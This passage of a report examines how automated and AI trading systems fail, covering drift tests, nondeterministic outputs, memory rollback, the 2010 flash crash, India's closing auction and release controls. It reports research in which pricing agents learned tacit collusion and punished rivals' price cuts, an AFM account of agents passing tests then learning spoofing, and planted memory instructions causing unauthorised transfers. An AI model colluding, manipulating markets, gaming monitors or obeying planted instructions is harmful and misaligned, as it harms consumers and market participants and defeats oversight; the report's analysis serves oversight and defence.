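The evidence is narrow. AllPath's only operator is the paper's first author, whose judgement the paper examines. The trades used simulated money, so they could not move the market. The periods with and without human approval came one after the other, so a change in the market could explain differences between them. Readers can check the daily record in a public journal, but Zhang's counts come from a private log. The paper is still useful as a detailed account of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often such failures happen or whether human approval made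 trading safer.

### No exact answer to check against

If the engine in the invented town uses a limit of 50 MW for a line that can carry 80 MW, someone can look up the right figure. But if a model predicts that the town needs 15 MW of reserve and demand then jumps by 20 MW, no document contains the number the model should have produced. The prediction was too low, but it may have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

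This weakens the definition of a fault as a departure from the market's rules. If the rules require the operator to use a model's prediction, using a bad prediction complies with them. MISO changed prices after the line-relief error of autumn 2025 because the software had used incorrect limits. After the shortage on 25 September, Potomac proposed changing future requirements. To correct that day's prices, MISO would have had to choose a requirement after the event, and participants could have disputed any figure it chose.

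Staff can still check the parts around the model, for example by confirming that it received current data and that the engine used its output. They can also set firm limits on the output, so that any breach is clearly a fault. Potomac's floor would be one such limit for MISO.

Comparing purchases with the customer's order is a simple check that would have exposed the fault in Knight's router. This check isn't possible for an AI agent told to manage a portfolio, because the agent decides for itself how much to buy and there is no order to compare with. A cap on the agent's total position still works, but it allows any bad decision that stays below the cap.

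In another of FMSB's illustrations, an AI system reads a bank's notes, emails and records of calls with clients and recommends worse prices for some clients. If two similar clients receive different prices, the bank may be unable to say why. FMSB expects there to be practical limits to how well complex models can be explained, and recommends monitoring their outputs more closely. Closer monitoring is sensible for a price forecast, which staff can compare with the actual price minutes later, but it works less well for a client's price, because no later event shows what a fair price would have been.

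### Drift, and a test for it

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Drift is a change in the data, or in the relationship between the data and the outcome, that makes a model's past performance a poor guide to its future performance. When more solar farms join a grid, a conventional program's least-cost formula remains correct, but a model trained on data from the old grid may become less accurate.

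MISO's solar capacity grew by 47 percent in the year to autumn 2025. Between 3 and 7 p.m., the demand left for other plants rose by an average of almost 12 GW, up from 7 GW, according to Milton. The training data for a model trained mainly on earlier years would have included few such evenings. This may have contributed to the model's missed days, but a model that had always been poor at predicting rare events would also have missed them. To distinguish between these explanations, MISO would need to compare the results with the model's performance on high-risk days when it was first used.

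One way to detect drift is to count how often reality falls outside the range that the model was supposed to cover. Suppose an operator sets its reserve to cover 99 percent of days. Let p be the expected share of misses, here 0.01, and n the number of days. If the model still works as intended and the days are independent, the chance of k or more misses is:

P(k or more) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with the sum running from i = 0 to i = k − 1

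C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i days out of n. The operator expects one miss in 100 days. The chances of zero, one, two and three misses are 36.6, 37.0, 18.5 and 6.1 percent, which add up to 98.2 percent. The chance of four or more is therefore only 1.8 percent, so four misses are a good reason to investigate.

The test is much worse at detecting drift than at avoiding false alarms. The table shows its results over 100 days if the true miss rate has risen from 1 to 3 percent.

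| Staff investigate after | Chance of a false alarm if the model is sound | Chance of noticing that misses have tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 misses | 26% | 81% |
| 3 misses | 8% | 58% |
| 4 misses | 2% | 35% |
| 5 misses | 0.3% | 18% |

An operator that waits for four misses will overlook a tripling of the risk about two-thirds of the time, even after more than three months. Hourly checks would provide more data, but less than it seems, because one storm can cause misses in ten consecutive hours. Such clusters also make false alarms more frequent than the formula suggests.

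Staff can detect some kinds of drift sooner by tracking the average size of the model's errors, which uses information from every day. This helps if errors are growing generally, but not much if the model fails only on extreme days, which is when MISO's model failed. For rare events, a fixed floor is safer than waiting for enough misses to prove that the model has a problem.

A trading agent can also cause drift itself, because its orders change the prices it learns from. FMSB describes a hypothetical agent that sees a price rise, fails to recognise that its own purchases caused it, and buys faster. Neither a test on past data nor paper trading would reveal this, because the agent's orders do not affect prices in either. Other risks arise when several such agents react to each other, even if each one works as designed.

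### Outputs that vary from run to run

Rerunning a conventional pricing engine is informative because the same data should produce the same prices. But a language model normally selects its words partly at random, so an agent given the same information may buy shares in one run and do nothing in the next.

A single rerun therefore proves little. If an agent places a disastrous order in 2 percent of runs, a rerun will look normal 98 percent of the time, and investigators might wrongly conclude that bad data caused the original order. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the bad order again, they would have to repeat the run 149 times, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. Tests before release have the same problem, since an agent can pass every test case once and still fail regularly in use.

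FMSB wants firms to establish, at a minimum, that a model's outputs are reproducible under equivalent conditions. Firms can reproduce a price forecast if they save the model and its inputs. With a language model, it is more realistic to aim to reproduce how often it makes each decision. AllPath also saves a transcript of every nightly review, including each request the agent made for data, so the operator can see what the agent did even if a new run would turn out differently. The transcript may not show why the agent made a decision, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer.

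### When the provider changes the model

Many firms will use a model that runs on another company's computers. AllPath, for example, reaches its language models through an online service. The provider can change such a model, or the software around it, without renaming the model. If the provider does not announce the change, the firm's own records will not show it.

An unannounced change removes one of the best clues for finding a fault. A recent update led AEMO's staff to the cause of their August 2022 fault, but a trading firm whose agent started behaving strangely after a change it wasn't told about might spend days examining its own code and data.

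A firm can look for such changes by giving the model the same set of saved market situations every day and comparing its decisions with earlier ones. Because the outputs vary, the firm has to run each situation many times and compare how often the model makes each decision. If an agent that used to buy in 10 out of 100 runs now buys in 30, something has probably changed, but a rise to 12 could easily be chance. This check costs money every day and finds only changes that affect the saved situations.

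The firm can also ask the provider for a fixed version of the model that the provider promises not to alter. The firm then controls when to switch, but only while the provider keeps that version available. Once the provider withdraws it, the firm cannot roll back to the old model, even if it saved its own software carefully.

### Rolling back a model and its memory

An earlier version of a learned model may have worked only because conditions were different. If drift caused the problem, that version is likely to be worse than the current one, since its training data includes even less from the new conditions. A better fallback is often a simple rule, such as a fixed reserve requirement set somewhat too high. It costs more on most days but does not depend on any model.

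A model that keeps learning from live data may have no distinct versions to roll back to, because every day's trading changes it slightly. The operator can restore an earlier state only if it has saved copies at regular intervals, and it then has to work out which copy predates the problem.

An AI agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Many agents also keep written notes, which they read before making later decisions. In AllPath's paper account, the agent had written 141 lessons, 37 notes on shares and 36 on strategies. AllPath stores these notes separately from the language model, so restoring the old model does not remove them, much as a restart did not remove NYSE's false auction record.

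The agent wrote one of AllPath's lessons after it noticed that delays in approval had caused trades at prices slightly different from those in its rules. It noted that differences within about 1 percent were normal and added "don't treat fills inside that zone as a rule flaw". The lesson is reasonable as long as slow approval is the cause. But if a software fault later caused trades 0.8 percent away from the intended price, following the lesson would lead the agent to ignore the evidence. Replacing the language model would not help, because the new one would be given the same lesson.

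Deleting a false observation may not be enough, because AllPath condenses its daily observations into lessons each night and the error can remain in a lesson. The agent can also change a strategy based on that lesson. To undo the damage, the operator has to check the observations, lessons and strategy files that came after the first mistake. This is possible because AllPath logs every change to its memory and keeps old versions of its strategies.

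Restoring all of these from a copy made before the mistake is quicker but discards valid changes. The agent altered 20 strategies in five weeks, so going back two weeks to remove one bad rule could undo many good ones. The operator can restore the old copy, then check the later changes and add back the valid ones.

Some of an agent's records should never be restored from an old copy. Suppose an agent held 1,000 shares on Monday and sold them on Wednesday. If the operator restores Monday's memory on Thursday, the agent may try to sell the shares again. Before it resumes trading, it needs its current positions and open orders from the broker. It also needs a correct record of which one-time rules have already been triggered, or it might repeat a trade.

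## What if every system works as designed and the market still fails?

The checks described so far mostly test one system at a time, such as a clearing engine, a firm's order limits or an agent's rules. Every system can pass its checks while the market still produces harmful prices, because some harms come from how systems affect each other. For example, many programs may respond in the same way to the same signal, or learning programs may settle on high prices without communicating.

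### Programs that respond alike

Suppose 100 trading programs each submit orders of about $1 million a minute, sometimes to buy and sometimes to sell. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the orders cancel out. The typical size of the combined order is

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of programs, s is the typical size of one program's order, and ρ is the correlation between any two programs' orders, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

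| Correlation | Typical combined order |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $33 million |
| 0.5 | $71 million |
| 1 | $100 million |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the pressure on the price. No firm can see this in its own records, because its program still trades about $1 million a minute and stays within its limits. Economists often call such behaviour herding, although the programs need not copy each other and may just use the same data or similar rules.

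Selling by automated programs can also trigger more selling. Suppose every 1 percent fall in price leads programs to sell enough shares to cause a further fall of g percent. An initial fall of 1 percent then grows to 1/(1 − g) percent, as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the total fall is 2 percent, and if g is 0.9, it is 10 percent.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

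Their account starts with an investment company that wanted to hedge its shares. At 2:32 p.m. it began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

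The futures price fell by about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. An automatic safeguard at CME then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped quoting when prices moved too fast, as designed. With few genuine quotes left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of minutes before.

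The trading records establish this sequence, but researchers disagree about how much each step mattered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern as the price fell. The official account does not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large deceptive orders, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Deliberate misconduct may therefore have contributed, but it does not explain why the selling program sped up or why so many quotes disappeared at once.

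### What algorithms did on 5 August 2024

On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4 percent, its largest one-day percentage fall since 1987, and the S&P 500 fell 3 percent. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates, and US employment figures had been weak. The Nikkei rose 10.2 percent the next day.

In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, a Bank for International Settlements study of the episode, Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) emphasise investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets. When the yen rose and the assets lost value, many of these investors had to sell to reduce their debts or provide more collateral. Programs that cut their holdings when prices become volatile may have added to the selling, but people in the same position would have sold too.

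The evidence is firmer for the VIX, an index of expected swings in US shares, which rose above 65 before the US market opened. In *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, Todorov and Vilkov (2024) traced much of the jump to wider gaps between the buying and selling quotes for rarely traded options. The index uses the midpoint of the two quotes, so it can rise sharply with little trading.

Neither study measured how much of the selling came from AI models. The IMF official's suggestion that AI-driven strategies influenced the fall is plausible but remains conjecture.

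### How programs can learn to keep prices high

A crash is at least easy to see. If programs learn to avoid competing, prices may be steady and look normal.

Suppose plants A and B in the invented town both have costs of $90 per MWh, and the town needs 20 MW from them, which either could supply alone. Competition should push the price down to about $90. If both offer at $200, each sells 10 MW and makes a profit of $1,100 an hour. Plant A could offer at $199, take all the sales and make $2,180 in one hour. But if plant B responded by offering at cost for the next five hours, plant A would forgo $5,500 in profit. A program that learned this from experience would keep its offer at $200, although nobody had told it to and it had never contacted plant B.

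Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs can learn such behaviour in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. It usually takes the best action but sometimes tries another at random. In the main experiment, two simulated firms repeatedly chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous round. The researchers measured the result as

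Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit, πN the profit under normal competition and πM the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. In the town, if the legal maximum price were $300, Δ would be 1,100/2,100, or 52 percent.

In the experiment, Δ was usually between 70 and 90 percent. It averaged 85 percent in the standard case with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. The programs had therefore learned to punish a price cut, which is strong evidence that the high prices did not result merely from a failure to learn.

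Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the idea to securities in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their learning traders have private information about an asset's value and trade alongside others whose orders are random. If informed traders buy aggressively, the price quickly reflects what they know and their profit disappears. The learning traders traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, while prices became less informative.

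They reached this result in two ways. With little random trading, the programs could tell from the price when someone had traded aggressively and learn to punish it. With more random trading, a few unlucky losses led each program to abandon aggressive orders for good, although those orders would have been profitable on average. Investigators would find no retaliation in the second case.

### Do these results apply to real markets?

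The main doubt is about speed. In Calvano and colleagues' standard case, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or 590 days at one price a minute, and market conditions would change long before then. However, a firm can train its program in a simulation before using it in the live market. It is less certain that behavior learned against a simulated rival would persist against a real one.

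The result also depends on how the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) let programs work out what other prices would have earned, instead of learning only from the price they chose. Prices then ended up much closer to the competitive level.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It found that in German areas with two or three petrol stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had adopted pricing software. This fits the theory, but the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used the software.

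The objection about speed is weaker for language models because they already have general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave a similar pricing task to agents built on GPT-4. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high the prices went.

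Tests of herding have given more mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models as traders in classic experiments where each trader has some private information and sees what others do. The models relied more on their own information than human participants had, but they could be led to follow others when they were told to maximise profit and following was the profitable choice. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market for language models and warned that models given similar instructions could act alike. All of these tests used artificial markets.

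### India's closing auction

In a current case in India, the market's design, and not only its software, caused the trouble. On 3 August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, changed how exchanges set the official closing prices of more than 200 shares. The closing price had been a volume-weighted average over the last 30 minutes of trading. Under the new system, normal trading stopped at 3:15 p.m. and a 20-minute auction followed. According to Business Today's *Explained*, the exchange collected orders and chose the single price at which the most shares could change hands.

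Index funds had asked for the auction because they need to trade at the official closing price. But that price also settled expiring futures and options, which continued to trade until 3:40.

The table shows the results on four days. For 13 August it uses the auction's reference price as the starting point.

| Day | Index | Before the auction | Official close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Nifty 50 | About 24,573 | 24,774 | +0.8% |
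| 4 August | Nifty 50 | 24,463 | 24,615 | +0.6% |
| 13 August | Sensex | 77,830 | 78,080 | +0.3% |
| 10 September | Sensex | 74,630 | 74,903 | +0.4% |

The first day's figures come from NDTV Profit's *Nifty's 200-Point Spike*. Nifty index futures barely moved during the first two auctions, so the jumps probably did not reflect new information about the companies.

Small percentage differences in the index mattered a great deal to options traders. For example, a Nifty option that expired on 4 August paid the amount by which the index closed above 24,500. At 3:15 the index was below that level, so the option seemed likely to expire worthless, but the official close made it worth 115 points.

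Few orders set these prices. The auction's turnover on 4 August was 15.4 billion rupees on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) and only 94 million on its rival, BSE, according to Sethuraman's *Closing auction sparks divergence in benchmark indices for second day*. Many high-frequency and other trading firms had stayed away or cut back. By early September, the founder of one quantitative firm told Reuters that it had cut its expiry-day volumes by 70 to 75 percent, according to Business Standard's *India's new closing auction pushes options traders to smaller bets*.

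It was sensible for each firm to leave an unpredictable auction, but their combined departures made it even less predictable, much as happened in the flash crash when quotes disappeared.

Traders soon called for SEBI to withdraw the auction, and some called for a one-day trading boycott on 12 August. SEBI refused to withdraw it. Shetty and Modak reported in *India's biggest stock market reform endures a rocky first week of trading* that officials told brokers the problems were temporary and urged them to send more orders. The gap between the index's levels before and after the auction had narrowed by the end of the first week.

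More orders did not reliably solve the problem. When index funds had to adjust their holdings on 31 August, the NSE auction handled a record $4.2 billion, 33 times its daily average. Chakraborty and Shetty report in *India's stock auction needs market makers as price swings persist* that about 60 stocks still finished at the auction's 3 percent price limit. They point to the absence of market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell. Indian rules make it hard to sell borrowed shares, so these firms could not easily meet a surge of buying.

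### Manipulation or a weak design?

On 12 August, SEBI's chairman said the regulator had seen no manipulation in the auction. A week later, SEBI issued an interim order alleging manipulation on 13 August by the JPMorgan unit Copthall Mauritius and the local firm Mansi Share and Stock Broking.

According to NDTV's *Market Regulator Bans JPMorgan Unit From Trading Over Sensex Price Rigging*, Copthall placed orders to buy 3.17 million shares, nearly 12 times as many as the next biggest participant, and cancelled almost a third. Mansi placed orders to sell 1.28 million and cancelled nearly all of them. SEBI alleged that the orders benefited both firms' options positions by moving the indicative price, the exchange's running estimate of the auction's result. In one episode, the Sensex rose 362 points in about two seconds.

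SEBI impounded 37 million rupees ($386,000) and barred both firms from trading until they repaid the money. *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported in September that SEBI had lifted the ban.

Even if the allegations are correct, they concern one day and do not explain the swings of the first week. But the design did reward such conduct. Suppose a trader pays 100 million rupees for shares in the auction and pushes the index up by 0.5 percent. If the shares fall back the next day, the trader loses about 0.5 million rupees. But if the trader also holds futures on 1 billion rupees' worth of the index, settling them at the inflated price brings in an extra 5 million.

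Others blamed algorithms. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reported on 9 October that Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the NSE, wanted traders to retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction. Retraining might bring some firms back, but it would not make shares easier to borrow, and an exchange has an obvious interest in blaming its customers' programs. *Improved closing auction* (2026), a Business Standard editorial, also attributes the swings in indicative prices to algorithmic traders who entered and cancelled orders, but it gives no figures for their share of orders.

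The editorial's figures on size offer a better explanation, which is that a very small market was setting the price for a very large one. The auction normally handled about 1 percent of daily share trading, compared with 10 percent or more at the New York exchanges. Derivatives turnover was more than 200 times share turnover, and so more than 20,000 times the auction's. The derivatives figure counts the full value of the underlying shares, so it greatly overstates the money at risk, and only contracts expiring that day depended on the auction. But the auction was still very small compared with the market that relied on its price.

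SEBI (2026) announced in September that it would review the link and decided on 15 October to remove it. From 7 December, expiring contracts would settle at an average price from the last 30 minutes of normal trading. The auction would still set official closing prices for shares, but in a shorter session from 3:30 to 3:40. The Tribune's *SEBI overhauls CAS framework and derivatives settlement norms* (2026) also reports that order entry closes at a random moment in the last two minutes. This makes it riskier to place a large order and plan to cancel it at the end.

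Outlook Business' *Sebi Reworks Closing Auction Weeks After Launch* (2026) notes that a late burst of orders can less easily distort a 30-minute average. But the average can still be manipulated, and SEBI had introduced the auction partly because large trades late in the day could distort the average. SEBI plans to review the new arrangement after a year, according to NDTV Profit's *SEBI's New CAS Timings To Kick In From Dec. 7*.

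The chairman maintained in October that the auction had worked well technically for shares, and he may be right. If the software always found the price that matched the most shares, it had no fault as defined here, and checking its output against the rules would not have raised an alarm.

### What a market-wide monitor would measure

To find such problems, someone has to combine information from several firms and markets.

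| Measure | What it could reveal | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between firms' orders | Programs that buy, sell or withdraw together | Orders from every linked market, with a common way to identify traders |
| Prices compared with costs | Weak competition, including tacit collusion | Sellers' true costs |
| Firms using the same AI provider | A shared cause of future errors | Which model influenced each order |
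| Contracts settled by a price, compared with trading that sets it | An incentive to move the price | Traders' positions across markets |

The last measure could have exposed the weakness in India's auction on its first day. The regulator also showed the value of combining data by comparing share orders with options positions. It issued its order within six days of the alleged manipulation, although such cases had often taken years. Shetty and Chakraborty, in *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders*, attribute this speed partly to the auction itself, because investigators had to examine only one short period.

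US regulators have more complete records than they did in 2010. The consolidated audit trail, which the SEC ordered after the flash crash, tracks orders for shares and listed options across exchanges. It does not cover futures, where the crash began, according to the official account, so investigators would still have to match it with separate futures records.

Unrelated traders may all sell after bad news, so a high correlation between programs' trades does not prove that the programs share a weakness. A monitor would need to compare it with the correlation on earlier days with similar news. Data from calm days may also be of little use in predicting how programs behave in a crisis.

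Comparing prices with costs works best in electricity markets, where monitors can estimate a plant's fuel costs. Potomac's mark-up test, described earlier, should flag an offer of $200 from a plant with costs of $90, whether a person or a program chose it. A share has no production cost to compare with its price. A monitor could instead examine the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, but a wide gap may reflect real risk.

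Information about AI providers is probably the hardest to obtain. Transaction reports in the EU include a code for the algorithm behind a trade, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms using the same model will appear unrelated. Even a full list of providers would not show which systems will behave alike, because one model can behave differently under different instructions, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A regulator could learn more by giving several firms' agents the same simulated market and comparing their orders.

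### Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, in which AI agents trade services with each other in a controlled market connected to real financial systems only through monitored channels. The proposal responds to the concern that a group of agents could have abilities that none of its members has.

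A monitor would watch for volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The response would come in stages, which could begin with higher fees or a speed limit for a few very active agents and end with a pause of all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

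A staged response might have suited the flash crash, where slowing the selling program could have helped without stopping anyone else. It would do little about collusion, which may produce calm prices and ordinary volumes. To detect collusion, Tomašev and colleagues propose searching the transaction network for suspicious patterns, such as circular trades or clusters of supposedly independent agents that fix prices. They also propose that agents deposit money before taking on important tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. It would be hard to decide whether to take the deposit if two programs had learned to charge high prices without exchanging a message.

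The paper presents no experiments with these measures and calls for prototypes, starting with narrow, controllable uses. Existing markets offer some evidence on the simplest measure, the pause. CME's five-second pause appears to have helped in 2010. China had the opposite experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent move in its main share index and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7 percent move. The index reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed, and the regulator suspended the rule.

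Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents, partly so that the agents can't game it. Secret limits might prevent a rush like the one in China, because nobody would know exactly when trading was about to stop. But firms also use published limits to plan for a halt, for example by keeping enough cash to cover positions they may be unable to sell.

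## What should be in place before an AI system acts in a live market?

Market-wide pauses take effect only after prices have moved, so a firm also has to limit what its own system can do from the first order. EU and US rules already require such limits for trading programs, with or without AI. The rules give less guidance on how to test a system that may behave differently each time it runs, or how much money it should trade at first.

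### EU rules for trading programs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, contains the most detailed rules, which have applied to investment firms since January 2018. A version is also part of UK law, according to *MiFID RTS 6* in the handbook of the FCA, the British regulator.

Before releasing a program, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's system. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm also sets limits in advance on the number of securities and exchanges, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the size of positions. According to the preamble, limits should be cautious and monitoring closer at this stage.

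Once the program is trading, software must block orders that are too large or too far from an acceptable price. It must also switch the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Knight Capital's router, whose orders were individually small. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch trading live and get alerts within five seconds. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately.

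The firm has to tell traders, risk staff and compliance staff about any change to how its systems work. AEMO's control room lacked this information in August 2022. Every year the firm reviews its programs and controls, and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Risk staff write a report on the review, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it.

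Most of these controls deal with the size, price and speed of orders. An agent that buys the wrong share in modest amounts at the market price could pass them all.

### The US market access rule

The US rule on credit and order limits, described earlier, also requires brokers to reject orders that look like duplicates and to send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule is still in the eCFR.

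According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC was concerned that some brokers did not properly control the risks of customers who traded electronically under the broker's identifier. The rule therefore regulates access to the market and does not prescribe how to test or release a trading program. This helps with AI agents, because a credit limit works even if nobody understands the agent's decisions. But a broker sets the limit to protect itself, so the limit may be far above what the customer can afford to lose.

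Limits can also become too loose over time. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, asks firms in its *Market Access Rule* whether they have automatic controls to reverse temporary changes to a customer's credit limit. Without these controls, an increase meant for one busy afternoon could still be in place when an agent fails months later.

### What European regulators expect of AI

In February, the EU's securities regulator published a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise trading programs (ESMA, 2026). It applies existing rules to AI and adds no new ones. The rules still apply when a person approves each order, if a computer has chosen the price, quantity or timing. They don't apply to software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

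The briefing recommends that firms consider retesting a program after retraining its model, changing its data source or using it in a new market. Small adjustments can also add up to a large, untested change. If an AI model produces signals for a conventional trading program, the firm should consider the full range of possible signals when it sets the program's limits. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to stop it without that company's consent.

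ESMA's work on order limits followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion and clicked past the warnings. Other controls blocked part of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. ESMA's briefing distinguishes warnings from "hard blocks", which a trader may not override. ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that a program sends to fill a larger one, which Knight did not do.

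*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study from April by the Dutch markets authority (AFM), found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that people normally still designed the approvals and controls. For agents that can place, change or cancel orders, it proposes a "sponsor of record", a person or company that answers for the agent's conduct. If an agent creates other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM wants authorities to settle such questions before firms use trading agents on a large scale.

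The study also describes ways an agent could pass its tests and misbehave later. It might learn that fake buy orders help it sell at a better price, although nobody taught it to manipulate the market. Later training can weaken earlier safeguards, so the AFM wants firms to show they still work after retraining. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted instructions in the stored memory of crypto-trading agents, which then made unauthorised transfers. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal this weakness.

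### Four stages of release

RTS 6 requires testing and initial limits but does not prescribe a sequence of stages. A sensible sequence starts by replaying past data, then moves to shadow running, in which the system receives live data but its output has no effect. The system then trades with small limits and finally with wider ones. The table gives possible requirements for a hypothetical agent that makes 200 decisions a day.

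| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | No serious error in 3,000 decisions, including days of crisis, and correct handling of old, missing and duplicate data | The agent stays here until it passes |
| Shadow running | No serious error in 15 trading days, and staff notice planted faults in time | A serious error, or a change of model, instructions or data source: back to replay |
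| Small live limits | Records match the broker's for every order, trading costs are close to the forecast, and a practice stop works | An order nobody can explain or a wrong record of positions: back to shadow running |
| Wider limits | The same evidence again after each increase | A breach of the loss limit, higher costs than forecast or slow detection: back to the previous limits |

An agent that makes a disastrous decision once in 1,000 times has a 95 percent chance of making at least one over 2,995 decisions, by the same arithmetic used earlier for repeated runs. If an agent gets through that many decisions, or about 15 days of trading, without a disastrous one, its error rate is probably lower than one in 1,000. Those 15 days may all be calm, so the replay also has to cover past crises.

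Replay is a less reliable test for language models, because their training data may include accounts of the events. A model tested on data from 5 August 2024 might have been trained on reports that the Nikkei rose 10 percent the next day. Its good decisions would then show only that the outcome was in its training data. Staff can reduce this problem by replaying days after the training data ends, although there may be few crises among them.

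Profit is poor evidence at every stage because luck affects it so much. Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.05 percent a day and its daily results typically vary by 1 percent. To distinguish that average from zero with the usual statistical confidence, the firm would need about (2 × 1 / 0.05)², or 1,600, trading days, which is more than six years. The firm can learn much more in a few weeks about whether the agent obeys its limits and keeps correct records.

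The firm should write down the requirements before each stage begins, or it may be tempted to excuse a failure by an agent that has been making money. After a fault, the agent should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed it, and staff should add the case to the replay tests.

### What shadow running cannot show

In shadow running, the agent's orders don't move prices, and other traders don't react to them. Suppose the agent decides to buy 10,000 shares when the best price on offer is $20.00, and expects to resell them at $20.02 for a profit of $200. Sellers are offering only 2,000 shares at $20.00, 3,000 at $20.02 and 5,000 at $20.05. A simple shadow record would show a cost of $200,000, but a real purchase would cost $200,310 and turn the expected profit into a loss of $110.

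A better simulation would use all the offers and calculate the higher cost correctly, but it still could not show how the market would react to the large purchase. Other programs might notice it and raise their prices, and the agent might respond by buying more. Small live trades reveal some of these reactions, but an order for 100 shares provides little evidence about an order for 10,000. The firm therefore needs to increase the limits in steps and compare actual trading costs with the forecast at each step.

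Shadow running also leaves out the exchange of messages with a broker, so the agent never has to deal with rejected orders, partly filled orders or late confirmations. A shadow test without a broker could not have revealed AllPath's false order records.

The operator of a clearing engine can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare every price. Such a comparison could have exposed AEMO's faulty update before its release. But even a full comparison doesn't test how the new version responds to the effects of its own earlier instructions, because power stations continue to follow the old one.

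A shadow system must also be unable to trade by accident. The safest arrangement is to give it login details that let it read market data but not send orders. A "test mode" setting is weaker protection, because a person or a software update can change it.

### How much can an agent lose before someone stops it?

The potential loss depends on how fast the agent trades and how long a fault lasts. Let r be the value of its orders per minute, s the share of that value lost because of the fault, and t the time in minutes from the first bad order to the last:

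loss = r × s × t

Suppose an agent may place $50,000 of orders a minute and a fault loses 2 percent of their value, or $1,000 a minute.

| Time until the agent stops | Orders placed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 minutes | $1 million | $20,000 |
| 8 hours, until a check at the end of the day | $24 million | $480,000 |

A firm willing to lose at most L can use the same formula to set the order limit, r = L / (s × t). With a maximum loss of $5,000 and 20 minutes to detect and stop a fault, the agent may place $12,500 of orders a minute. If the only check comes after eight hours, the limit falls to about $520 a minute.

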